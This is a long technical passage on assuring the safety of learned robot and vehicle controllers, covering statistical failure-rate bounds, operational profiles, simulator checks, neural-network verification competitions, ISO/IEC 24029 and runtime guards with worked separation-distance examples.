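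The second system was a four-rotor drone that had to reach a height of 0.92 metres within a second and then stay between that height and 1.5 metres. Twelve numbers described its starting condition. The shape missed some of the failures, so the team took only 15 percent of the tests from it. With a million tests and a confidence of 99.9999 percent, the new method gave an upper bound of 1.38 percent on the failure rate, and ordinary random testing gave 1.43 percent. The reference estimate was 1.37 percent.

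These results show that the bound works for failure rates near 1 percent, but certifiers usually care about much lower rates, where the formula's last term becomes a problem. At 95 percent confidence, this term is about 8.6/((1 − α)N), so the bound can never be lower than about 8.6/N, nearly three times the 3/n that ordinary tests give when none fails. For the delivery robot, with 1,000 tests and α at one half, the term alone is 1.7 percent, and reducing it to one in a million would take about 17 million tests. By a rough calculation, a half-and-half mixture beats ordinary random testing only if the ordinary tests would have produced about a hundred failures.

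The bound is high because it has to allow for failures outside the shape, where the testers have only ordinary random tests. Targeting estimates a known danger precisely with few tests, but it can't rule out other dangers with so few. Neither system in the experiments used a neural network for control, so the results also don't show how well a surrogate can find the risky region of a learned component.

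### Adding up the input space cell by cell

Another approach is to divide the whole input space into small cells and assess each one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, developed such a model for image classifiers. If cell i has probability Opᵢ in use and the network gets a share λᵢ of its inputs wrong, the overall failure rate is

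λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Suppose a network's inputs fall into three cells. The first makes up 90 percent of use and fails on 1 input in 100,000, so it contributes 9 failures per million inputs. The second makes up 9.99 percent and fails on 1 in 10,000, which contributes about 10 more. The third makes up only 0.01 percent but fails on half its inputs, which contributes 50. A search that found the third cell would have found the largest source of failures. If that cell made up only one in 10 million inputs, its failures would hardly affect the total.

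The team makes the cells small enough that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate how often each cell occurs from a sample of inputs, spreading some probability around each observed input. They draw random inputs within each cell and count the network's mistakes. If a cell contains examples with different labels, they cautiously assume that the network gets everything in it wrong. Most cells contain no examples, and for those they take the network's most common answer as correct.

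The experiments tested the model on three sets of points in a square, one of them from a Siemens Mobility challenge, and on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs).

| Data | Error on the ordinary test set | Average failing share of a cell | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
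| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The last two columns differ only because of the operational profile. On MNIST, the cells where the network is fragile are uncommon in use, so weighting by the profile cuts the failure rate to about a third. On the Siemens points, the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where many inputs fall, so weighting raises the rate.

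The first column is harder to reconcile with the last. The team assumes the data are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive in use. If so, the ordinary test error estimates the same failure rate, yet the model's figure is about a tenth of the test error for the sparse points and nearly three times the test error for CIFAR10. The low figure probably comes from the empty cells. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout one of them, the majority vote treats that answer as correct and counts no failures. The high figure may come from assuming all inputs within a cell are equally likely, since a photograph with randomly changed pixels may not resemble anything a camera would produce.

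Zhao, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate the operational profile for inputs as complex as images, to find the correct label where no person has supplied one, to know how inputs vary within a cell, to find rare failures inside it efficiently, and to choose a fair sample of cells when there are too many to test. The square needed 62,500 cells, 250 along each side. With ten dimensions instead of two, the same spacing would give about 10²⁴ cells, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. For the images, the team therefore compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most common cells. They also assume that the errors in their estimates for different cells are independent, and concede that this is hard to justify.

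*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to robots. It replaced the full set of cells with a random sample of small regions around images already collected. This makes the calculation feasible but leaves out any part of the input space without an image. The paper applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and gas tanks, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign.

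In both cases they compared a normally trained network with one also trained on adversarial examples. The extra training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure rate. On the wheeled robot, it reduced average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81, which a measure of robustness alone would not have shown. The team warns that such a large loss can make the network less reliable overall.

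For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues also traced how a misclassified object could lead to erratic steering and then to a collision, so that they could derive a limit on misclassifications from a limit on collisions. They suggested using human divers as a benchmark for the collision limit, but the necessary records may not exist.

A developer could avoid some of the difficulties with images by using whole situations as cells. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the same sum for driving scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out. There are far fewer scenarios than possible images, and traffic records show how often many of them occur. But a scenario is much less uniform than a small cell, so each scenario needs more tests.

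### When the operational profile is wrong

In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article on the Dietrich method, DNV stresses that any such bound holds only if the assumed distribution matches real use, the simulator is accurate enough and the statistical conditions are met.

An error in the operational profile carries over to the estimated failure rate. If heavy spray at dusk makes up 1 in 10,000 situations instead of 1 in 100,000, the delivery robot's failure rate is 40 in a million instead of 4. Running more tests in the spray would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

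Measuring the profile is easier than measuring the failure rate, because it only takes a recording of ordinary operation, without labeling it or waiting for a failure. But a fleet still has to record 10 million situations to see one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 about 100 times, which would be enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly 20 percent.

The profile also changes with new roads, roadworks, seasons and customers. Salako and Muhammad therefore restrict each calculation to a fixed slice of operation, such as one software version at signalled junctions on dry days within a narrow range of speeds. Their example is a monitor that decides whether to let a car's plan go ahead or to intervene. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangers. If the log recorded only the total of four mistakes, an assessor could not tell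 how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that conclusions from such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

Even a detailed log leaves some outcomes uncertain. When the monitor brakes and no crash follows, someone has to work out whether there would have been one without the braking.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulated failure rate is useful only if the machine fails about as often in simulation as in reality. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show how to check this with an invented example. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The developer wants 95 percent confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but the data support only 83 percent. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91 percent. The simulator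 meets the requirement only after the developer improves it and runs another 2,000 simulations, which produce 58 near misses (2.9 percent).

This check works for near misses because they are common. If the real failure rate is one in a million, 500 real scenarios will almost certainly contain no failures, and a simulator that never produces one would appear to match them perfectly. The paper acknowledges this and says that confidence in the simulator then has to come partly from its physical models and the quality of its development.

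Testers can also correct for a simulator's errors, as well as check for them. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran some tests both on a real robot arm and in a matching simulation. They added the average difference in score (real minus simulated) to the average score from a much larger set of simulations. If the real robot scores 5 points lower than the simulated one on the paired tests, the method takes about 5 points off the simulated average.

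How much this helps depends on whether the simulator predicts which individual trials will go well. With 60 paired tests and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated scores, the method reached the same precision with more than 25 percent fewer real trials. For the vision-language-action model π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 percent. When the team left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and the reduction disappeared.

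Extra simulations eventually stop helping because the correction depends on the real trials. In the first experiment, the width of the 90 percent confidence interval for the average score fell only from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is useful for comparing two robots at picking up toy food, but much too wide for measuring a failure rate of one in a million.

### When the search misses a region

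Importance sampling can also give a badly wrong answer even when the profile and the simulator are both correct. Suppose the delivery robot has a second weakness that the search did not find, which makes it fail every time it meets a type of situation that occurs 1 time in 10,000. The 500 ordinary tests have about a 5 percent chance of including such a situation. In the other 95 percent of cases, the testers report a failure rate of 4 in a million when the true rate is 104 in a million.

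An estimated failure rate can be far too low without any sign of the error in the results. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a mathematical example that has two separate failure regions. A common method for choosing the test distribution found only one of them. Its estimate was about 50 percent too low, yet the error calculated from its own samples was less than 5 percent. Another widely used method, which works towards the failures in stages, gave an estimate 30 to 40 percent too low.

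One solution is to learn a region of inputs large enough to contain every failure, then estimate the probability that an input falls inside it. The region also contains some safe inputs, so the result is an upper bound on the failure rate. In a simulation of an automated car following a human driver, this took about 1,000 runs and less than seven minutes. The researchers estimate that ordinary random testing would have taken 3.7 months.

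The guarantee depends on the assumption that if a situation causes a failure, every more extreme situation does too. This is plausible for a leading car that brakes harder and harder, but much less so for a neural network that reads signs, which might fail with a small sticker in one corner and succeed with a larger one. Searching for many different kinds of failure makes it less likely that a whole region of failures goes unnoticed, but it does not give a probability that no failures remain.

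### When a person chooses the input

All these methods need to know how likely each input is to occur in use. An input that someone chooses in order to cause a failure has no natural frequency to measure. As with the patched stop sign, how often it appears depends on the weakness that the test is supposed to measure.

Retraining can make accidental failures much rarer without stopping someone who searches for them. Suppose a car misreads one stop sign in a million because of dirt and damage, and retraining removes 99 percent of those failures, so the accidental failure rate falls to one in 100 million. A vandal who finds one of the remaining patterns will still make the car misread the sign every time, although finding one may take longer.

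Deliberate acts can have stable statistics. Insurers estimate burglary rates, and a city can count its defaced signs. These figures stop being useful when people's behaviour changes, for instance after somebody publishes a new adversarial patch or prompt.

Testers can measure how often an attempt succeeds, given what the attacker knows and how many tries they get. Suppose a car misses 30 percent of the stop signs that carry a particular patch. If one approach to a stop sign in 10 million involves a patched sign, the patch causes 3 misses in every 100 million approaches. If the patch spreads to one approach in 10,000, the rate rises a thousandfold to 3 in 100,000, with no change to the car. Testers can measure the 30 percent, but they have to assume how many patches people will put up. A certifier who is unwilling to rely on that assumption needs evidence that covers every input an attacker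 could choose.

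## Mathematical proofs of robustness

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set. For a stop-sign detector, the set might contain every image whose pixel values are all within 1 of those in a given photograph, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. If the certificate is valid, no attacker can find a failure in that set, and the guarantee holds without any estimate of how likely each image is.

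A search that finds no failures does not guarantee that none exist, because they may lie where the search did not look. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition between verifiers, which are programs that try to prove or refute stated properties of neural networks. The designers of one set of 60 problems planted failures that standard gradient-based searches tend to miss. A simple verifier that relied on such a search found none of them, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

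A certificate usually guarantees that the output stays the same across a set of inputs, which is useful only if the original output was correct. If a detector misclassifies the original photograph, the certificate guarantees the same mistake for every image in the set.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation calculates the range of values each neuron in a network can take, layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with two neurons, and a small extension of the example shows the main methods.

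Suppose a network has two neurons and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One neuron calculates y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the other calculates y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each neuron replaces a negative result with zero, a common operation called ReLU, and the network outputs the sum of the two results. If the output is a robot's speed, the robot might be required to stay below 2.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂. After ReLU, each lies between 0 and 2, so their sum lies between 0 and 4. This upper bound is too high to prove the requirement, although the true maximum is only 2. The method treats the neurons as independent, but they cannot both reach 2 at once, because y₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and y₂ only when x₂ is −1.

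Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. To find an upper bound, it replaces ReLU with a straight line that never falls below ReLU. For a neuron whose value y before ReLU is between −2 and 2, that line is y/2 + 1. Adding the lines for both neurons gives (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2. Since y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, this equals x₁ + 2, which is at most 3 because x₁ is at most 1. This bound is better but still above 2.5.

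The verifier can then split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If both neurons are positive, the output is y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the output equals that neuron's value, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, the output is 0. The speed therefore never exceeds 2, which proves the requirement.

The interval and linear methods never prove a false statement, but they can fail to prove a true one. Splitting determines whether a statement is true if the verifier has enough time. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). Good verifiers rule out most of them in large groups, but no known method is fast for every network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard and that verifiers for large networks therefore usually allow some inconclusive results.

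### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. A program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. A small deliberate change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the most common answer when that answer has a large majority.

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the majority answer stays the same for every change smaller than the radius

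R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where p₁ is the probability of the most common answer, p₂ is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives about 2.33 and −2.33. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The radius limits the distance between the original and altered images, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning one colour pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of about 1.73, which is outside the radius. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by only 0.003, less than one brightness step.

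Certifying a larger radius takes many more noisy copies. By the 3/n rule, if about 300 copies all get the same answer, p₁ is at least 0.99 with 95 percent confidence. Raising that bound to 0.9999 takes about 30,000 copies and increases the radius only to 1.86. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but too much noise hides the sign. The guarantee applies to the majority vote rather than the original network, so the machine has to use the vote in operation.

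*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that generate text or robot commands. The extended method sorts each response into a category, such as a particular service-robot command or a harmful reply, and certifies the category. According to the paper's analysis, 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough with little loss, provided the sorting error rate is limited. A certificate for the command "pick up the cup" would not cover the path the arm takes to reach the cup.

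### From one prediction to a moving machine

A robot's network makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes what the camera shows next. Reachability analysis bounds the set of states that the robot can reach under its controller. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's output for all of them, uses a model of the robot's motion to calculate the next set, and repeats.

Suppose a robot is rolling towards a wall between 9.9 and 10.1 metres away. A verifier proves that for every distance in that range, the network commands a speed between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second. If the robot holds that speed for one second, it will be between 8.8 and 9.2 metres from the wall, and the next step of the calculation starts from that range, which is twice as wide as the first. After many steps, the range may include a collision that could never happen, and the proof then fails even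 though the robot is safe.

Many well-known proofs about aircraft systems cover only single decisions. ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each. The competition included 186 properties of these networks to check, some of which originally took days. Several verifiers have now settled all of them within a limit of about two minutes per property, proving 139 and refuting 47. These results show which advice a network gives in a stated situation, but not whether the aircraft stay apart afterwards.

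The competition also included a simulated four-rotor drone that moves in two dimensions, together with its controller. The network to be verified has 275 parameters, and six numbers describe the drone's state. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number, instead of following the flight step by step. If the number falls at every step from every state in a region, the drone can never leave that region. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 68 of 80 randomly chosen parts of the state space and found counterexamples in the other 12. The designers used a second small network to approximate the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only if that approximation is good enough.

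### How large a network a verifier can handle

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 problems.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller and flight model | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
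| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network, and its 18 properties range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. But parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and the proofs had to cover changes of only one brightness step, yet more than a third of the transformers' properties remained unsettled. Most VLAs are built from transformers, which multiply quantities that both depend on the input, making tight bounds harder to calculate.

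The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to the patched stop sign. The designers chose nine photographs of German signs and asked whether the label would stay the same after brightness changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps. No verifier proved any of the 45 properties. The networks stored most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory, so networks of other designs may do better.

Developers can train a network to be easier to certify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66 percent against changes of two brightness steps. A network of the same design, trained to withstand eight steps, was correct on 57 percent and certifiably correct on 35 percent. How often a machine will encounter an image with a certificate again depends on the operational profile.

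An assessor also has to trust the verifier. One entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The designers of those problems had removed images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other problems. A team at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it received no penalties in the main track.

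Rounding can make a result ambiguous even when the verifiers have no bugs. In a set of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties while two other verifiers refuted 17, so at least one property was both proved and refuted. The scoring rules allow this, because a counterexample earns points even if its output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues would like verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

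There appears to be no robustness proof for a whole vision-language-action model. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, some 50 times as many as VGG-16. Proof methods are still limited for language models too. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the behaviour of attention, a central operation in transformers, within single layers of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. *BlockCert* (2025) analyses a model with 1.1 billion parameters but offers no formal guarantee that covers all possible inputs.

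### A certificate for a VLA

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, avoid the size problem by treating the VLA as a black box. Their method covers an attacker who can put any pattern at all into one part of the camera image, up to a fixed size. It uses a set of masks chosen so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. At each decision, the program does the following:

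1. It covers the image with one mask and records the movements that the VLA outputs.
2. It adds each mask in turn as a second mask and compares the new movements with the recorded ones.
3. If they all agree within a tolerance, the robot carries out the recorded movements. If not, the program starts again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, although the program cannot identify which one. The robot's movements are therefore close to what the VLA would have output with the patch hidden, whatever pattern the attacker chose. A complete run is certified only if every decision passes. If no first mask passes, the program uses an uncertified movement instead. A certifier would probably want the robot to stop in that case.

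With ten masks, a decision can take up to 111 runs of the VLA, although 12 are enough if the first mask passes.

Lu and colleagues set the tolerance from runs without an attack. With 99 such runs and an allowed rejection rate of 5 percent, they would rank the runs by how much the movements disagreed and use the 95th smallest disagreement as the tolerance. The tolerance therefore reflects how much the VLA's movements normally vary when masks hide parts of the scene. It does not account for how close the arm may come to a person. The certificate guarantees that the task succeeds only if the VLA would have succeeded with the masks in place.

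### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general, not only in safety functions. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background but sets no requirements. It describes a workflow in which developers state robustness goals, plan and conduct tests, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether they have met the goals. They can use statistical methods, formal proofs or empirical methods such as field trials.

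Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is an international standard on formal proofs. It requires developers to describe the domain, meaning the set of possible inputs, by clearly defined attributes. They can then try to prove four kinds of property:

- **Stability:** the output stays the same, for example when someone rotates a picture of a car by up to 5 degrees.
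- **Sensitivity:** the output varies by no more than a stated amount.
- **Relevance:** the inputs that influence the output most are the right ones, such as the wheels when the network identifies a vehicle.
- **Reachability:** the machine avoids a set of failure states or reaches a set of goal states.

For stability, developers must state which inputs and outputs the claim covers. For reachability, they need a model of the environment and a set of starting states. Either analysis can produce a proof, a counterexample or neither. The standard provides a method but no pass mark, so the developer chooses how large a change to cover, and an assessor has to ask the developer to justify that choice.

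Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* will cover statistical methods. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still list it as under development. The draft, dated December 2025, requires developers to set and justify thresholds before the assessment. It measures adversarial robustness by how often standard attacks of a fixed maximum size cause a wrong answer. A low rate would show that those attacks usually failed, but it would not prove that the network is robust to all attacks of that size.

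### Whether the proved changes match real ones

Most certificates cover small changes to pixel values, but the failures that worry a certifier usually involve other kinds of change. A new object changes a few hundred pixels completely, glare can wash out half the image, and a reworded command changes no pixels at all. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series also warns that a certificate for one test image does not extend to any other. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for such systems and recommends statistical guarantees instead.

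Researchers have responded by proving properties over more realistic changes. In one set of competition problems, the camera moves in an indoor scene. The designers calculated the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. Verifiers proved that the label stays the same in 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six, though these counterexamples may combine pixel values that never occur together in a real movement. The movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot's camera shakes far more than that.

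A more promising approach puts an image generator in front of the network. In another set of problems, the generator draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead. One input sets the distance to that vehicle and four others vary the surroundings. The verifier has to prove that the network estimates the distance correctly for every image the generator can produce within a small range of those five inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 properties and refuted 12. The aircraft-taxiing problems use the same idea, with two inputs for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in its surroundings. Such a proof can cover large, coordinated changes to thousands of pixels. However, it covers glare only if the generator can produce it, and someone has to show that the generated images resemble what the camera records.

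CertVLA addresses the objection about new objects more directly, because it allows any change within a bounded region. A certificate that the robot's movements stay the same is useful if the change is a sticker, which the robot should ignore. But if a knife or a hand is in the robot's path, the safe response is to move differently, so the same certificate would be evidence of a hazard.

Robustness to rewording is even harder to prove. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word commands. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that proving a property of every text up to a given length is infeasible unless the set of texts has structure that a verifier can exploit. One set of competition problems works around this by converting each sentence into 30 numbers and drawing a box around the rewordings of a sentence. A small network must then classify every point in the box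 correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and refuted it for the other 662. The proofs don't cover the much larger network that converts the sentences, or rewordings that fall outside the box.

A developer can make the problem easier by accepting only a fixed list of commands, or by proving safety for a simple override controller instead of the vision-language-action model (VLA).

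## Certifying a guard around the learned component

A runtime guard is a separate component that checks the learned component's actions during operation and can override them. If a simple guard can prevent every harm that a vision-language-action model (VLA) could cause, a certifier can assess the guard and leave the VLA uncertified. A search might still find hundreds of inputs that make the VLA fail, but the guard would keep those failures from injuring anyone.

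Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) argue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a guard is generally easier to verify than the main controller, because it only has to keep the machine out of danger, not do the job well. Verifying the guard doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. This would save a lot of work for a developer whose test record otherwise starts again after each retraining. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, also describes non-AI protection for AI-controlled equipment.

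Their opening example has a human pilot in place of the learned component. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, which needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying, detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. It rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

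Hobbs and colleagues caution that a guard does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Suppose a guard misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the VLA attempts one dangerous action a year, the guard lets one through about every 1,000 years. If someone publishes a prompt that makes the VLA attempt 100 a day, that becomes one every ten days.

### How a guard decides when to intervene

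A guard has a monitor that measures the machine's position and motion, a decision rule, and a fallback controller that can bring the machine to a safe state. The decision rule has to act early, because a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the machine can still avoid breaking a safety limit. If a car can brake at *a* m/s² and is *d* metres from a wall, its highest safe speed is √(2*ad*) m/s. With *a* = 8 and *d* = 25, that is 20 m/s.

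Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, but this becomes very difficult for machines with many moving parts. The guard can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre repeatedly during operation, and intervene when the manoeuvre is about to stop working. This requires much less computation, but the simulation has to predict the real manoeuvre accurately.

Some guards hand control to the fallback completely, as on the F-16. Others change the main controller's command as little as possible, often by using a control barrier condition, which limits how fast a machine may approach the edge of its safe set. Let h be a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, such as the distance in metres to a zone the robot must not enter. The condition is

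dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. Suppose α(h) is 0.25h. Four metres from the zone, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 2 metres the limit is 0.5, and at 40 centimetres it is 0.1. A robot that starts outside the zone and always obeys the limit never enters it.

At each moment, the guard looks for the command closest to the VLA's that satisfies the condition. If the VLA commands the robot to move straight towards the zone at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, the guard halves the speed. It leaves a command to move parallel to the edge unchanged.

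The robot also has to be able to slow down as fast as the condition requires. With α(h) equal to 10h, it could keep moving at 1 metre per second until it was 10 centimetres from the zone, and would then have to brake at 10 metres per second squared. If its brakes are weaker than that, it will enter the zone even though the mathematics is correct. Engineers can prevent this by including the braking distance in h.

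### The distance at which a robot must begin to stop

For a robot arm near people, the usual guard is speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot as a person approaches. It relies on the protective separation distance, the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop before contact. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a simplified version of the standard formula:

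S = (v_r + v_h) × t_r + (v_r/2 + v_h) × t_s + M.

Here v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, t_r is the reaction time, t_s is the stopping time and M is the sum of the margins. The margins allow for errors in the measured positions and for how far a person can reach in before the sensor detects them. The second term uses half the robot's speed because the robot slows steadily to a stop.

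Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The guard takes 0.1 seconds to react, the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and the margins add 0.2 metres. The two move 0.26 metres closer during the reaction and 0.63 metres closer during the stop, so the guard must begin to react when the person is 1.09 metres away.

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 metres of this, so the assumed walking speed matters a great deal. The 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. Someone running at 3 metres per second would need a distance of 1.65 metres, and would reach the robot in the example before it stopped. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 metres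 per second because the workspace is small. Its robot is also slower and stops sooner than the one in the example, so the distance is about 0.35 metres. Using the standard's walking speed would add 0.18 metres.

The times matter just as much. If the robot took a full second to stop, the distance would be 2.56 metres. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that to reach a given integrity level, developers have to use validated worst-case times that allow for hardware faults.

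Many robot cells measure the distance to people with a laser scanner, as *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes. The robot stops when somebody enters an inner protective field, and slows in proportion to how far they have come into an outer warning field. If the fields end at 1.1 and 2.1 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.6 metres away. This calculation does not depend on the task the VLA is carrying out.

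Such a guard can stop the robot more often than necessary. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute these extra stops to the assumption that people keep walking at a constant speed. They also measure the person's acceleration and use it to predict how close the person will come while the robot stops. This can reduce stops, but an assessor then has to check the acceleration measurement too.

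### A certified arm without a fence

The Mantis Robotics MR-1 is an industrial arm that works near people without a fence. D2P Magazine, drawing on the manufacturer's press release, reports that SGS Fimko has certified the arm to ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, and to ISO 13849-1. The arm continuously detects moving objects within its range and adjusts its speed and behaviour. It has 47 safety functions, all at PL d, which covers the same range of dangerous failure rates as SIL 2.

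At the arm's top speed of 10 metres per second, the formula gives a protective distance of 3.3 metres with the times and margins from the example. This is an overestimate, because the arm reaches only 0.9 metres, but it shows why such a fast robot has to slow down well before a person is close.

If every command passes through the safety functions, a customer could in principle let a VLA plan the arm's movements without changing how the arm detects people and slows down. The manufacturer presents the technology as a foundation for AI-controlled robots and humanoids. It also credits "Physical AI" for the arm's speed near people, but D2P Magazine doesn't report whether any certified function uses a learned network. If one did, an assessor would need very different evidence. The arm's certificate can't establish that a customer's use of it is safe, since the customer may attach a blade or have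 it carry hot liquid.

### Which found failures the guard blocks

The table applies a separation guard with its own laser scanner to failures described earlier. For the stop sign failure, the assumed guard is a similar one that brakes a car for obstacles in its path.

| Found failure | Does the guard prevent the harm? |
|---|---|
| A reworded command makes the robot swing a knife towards a person | Yes, if the guard measures the distance from the tip of the blade |
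| Altered camera images steer the arm towards a person | Yes, because the scanner does not use those images |
| A long prompt persuades the robot to push somebody | Yes |
| The robot picks up a knife lying on the object it was told to fetch | No, but it cannot carry the knife up to a person |
| A misshapen mug slips out of the gripper | No, since stopping the arm does not stop the mug |
| A patch hides a stop sign from a car | No, because the road ahead may be clear until another car crosses it |

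The guard works best against the failures that sound most alarming, in which a robot moves towards a person. It handles all of them, including those no search has found yet, with one measurement.

However, stopping 1.1 metres from everyone prevents a robot from doing some of the work people want it for, such as handing a patient a cup. ISO/TS 15066 offers an alternative that allows contact but limits the force and pressure the robot can apply. A gentle push that may be harmless from a padded gripper is dangerous if the gripper is holding a knife.

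### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but it is unsafe for a car on a motorway. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes three responses when a monitor detects a problem. The machine can stop, switch to a backup that keeps it working, or continue with reduced performance, for instance by driving more slowly with a longer following distance.

A fallback that keeps the vehicle moving requires information about where it is safe to go. An aircraft can circle at a safe height, and Hobbs and colleagues describe guards that compute such circles. A car that has to reach the hard shoulder must detect the lane markings and check for other traffic, so its fallback may need much of the perception that the guard was supposed to make unnecessary.

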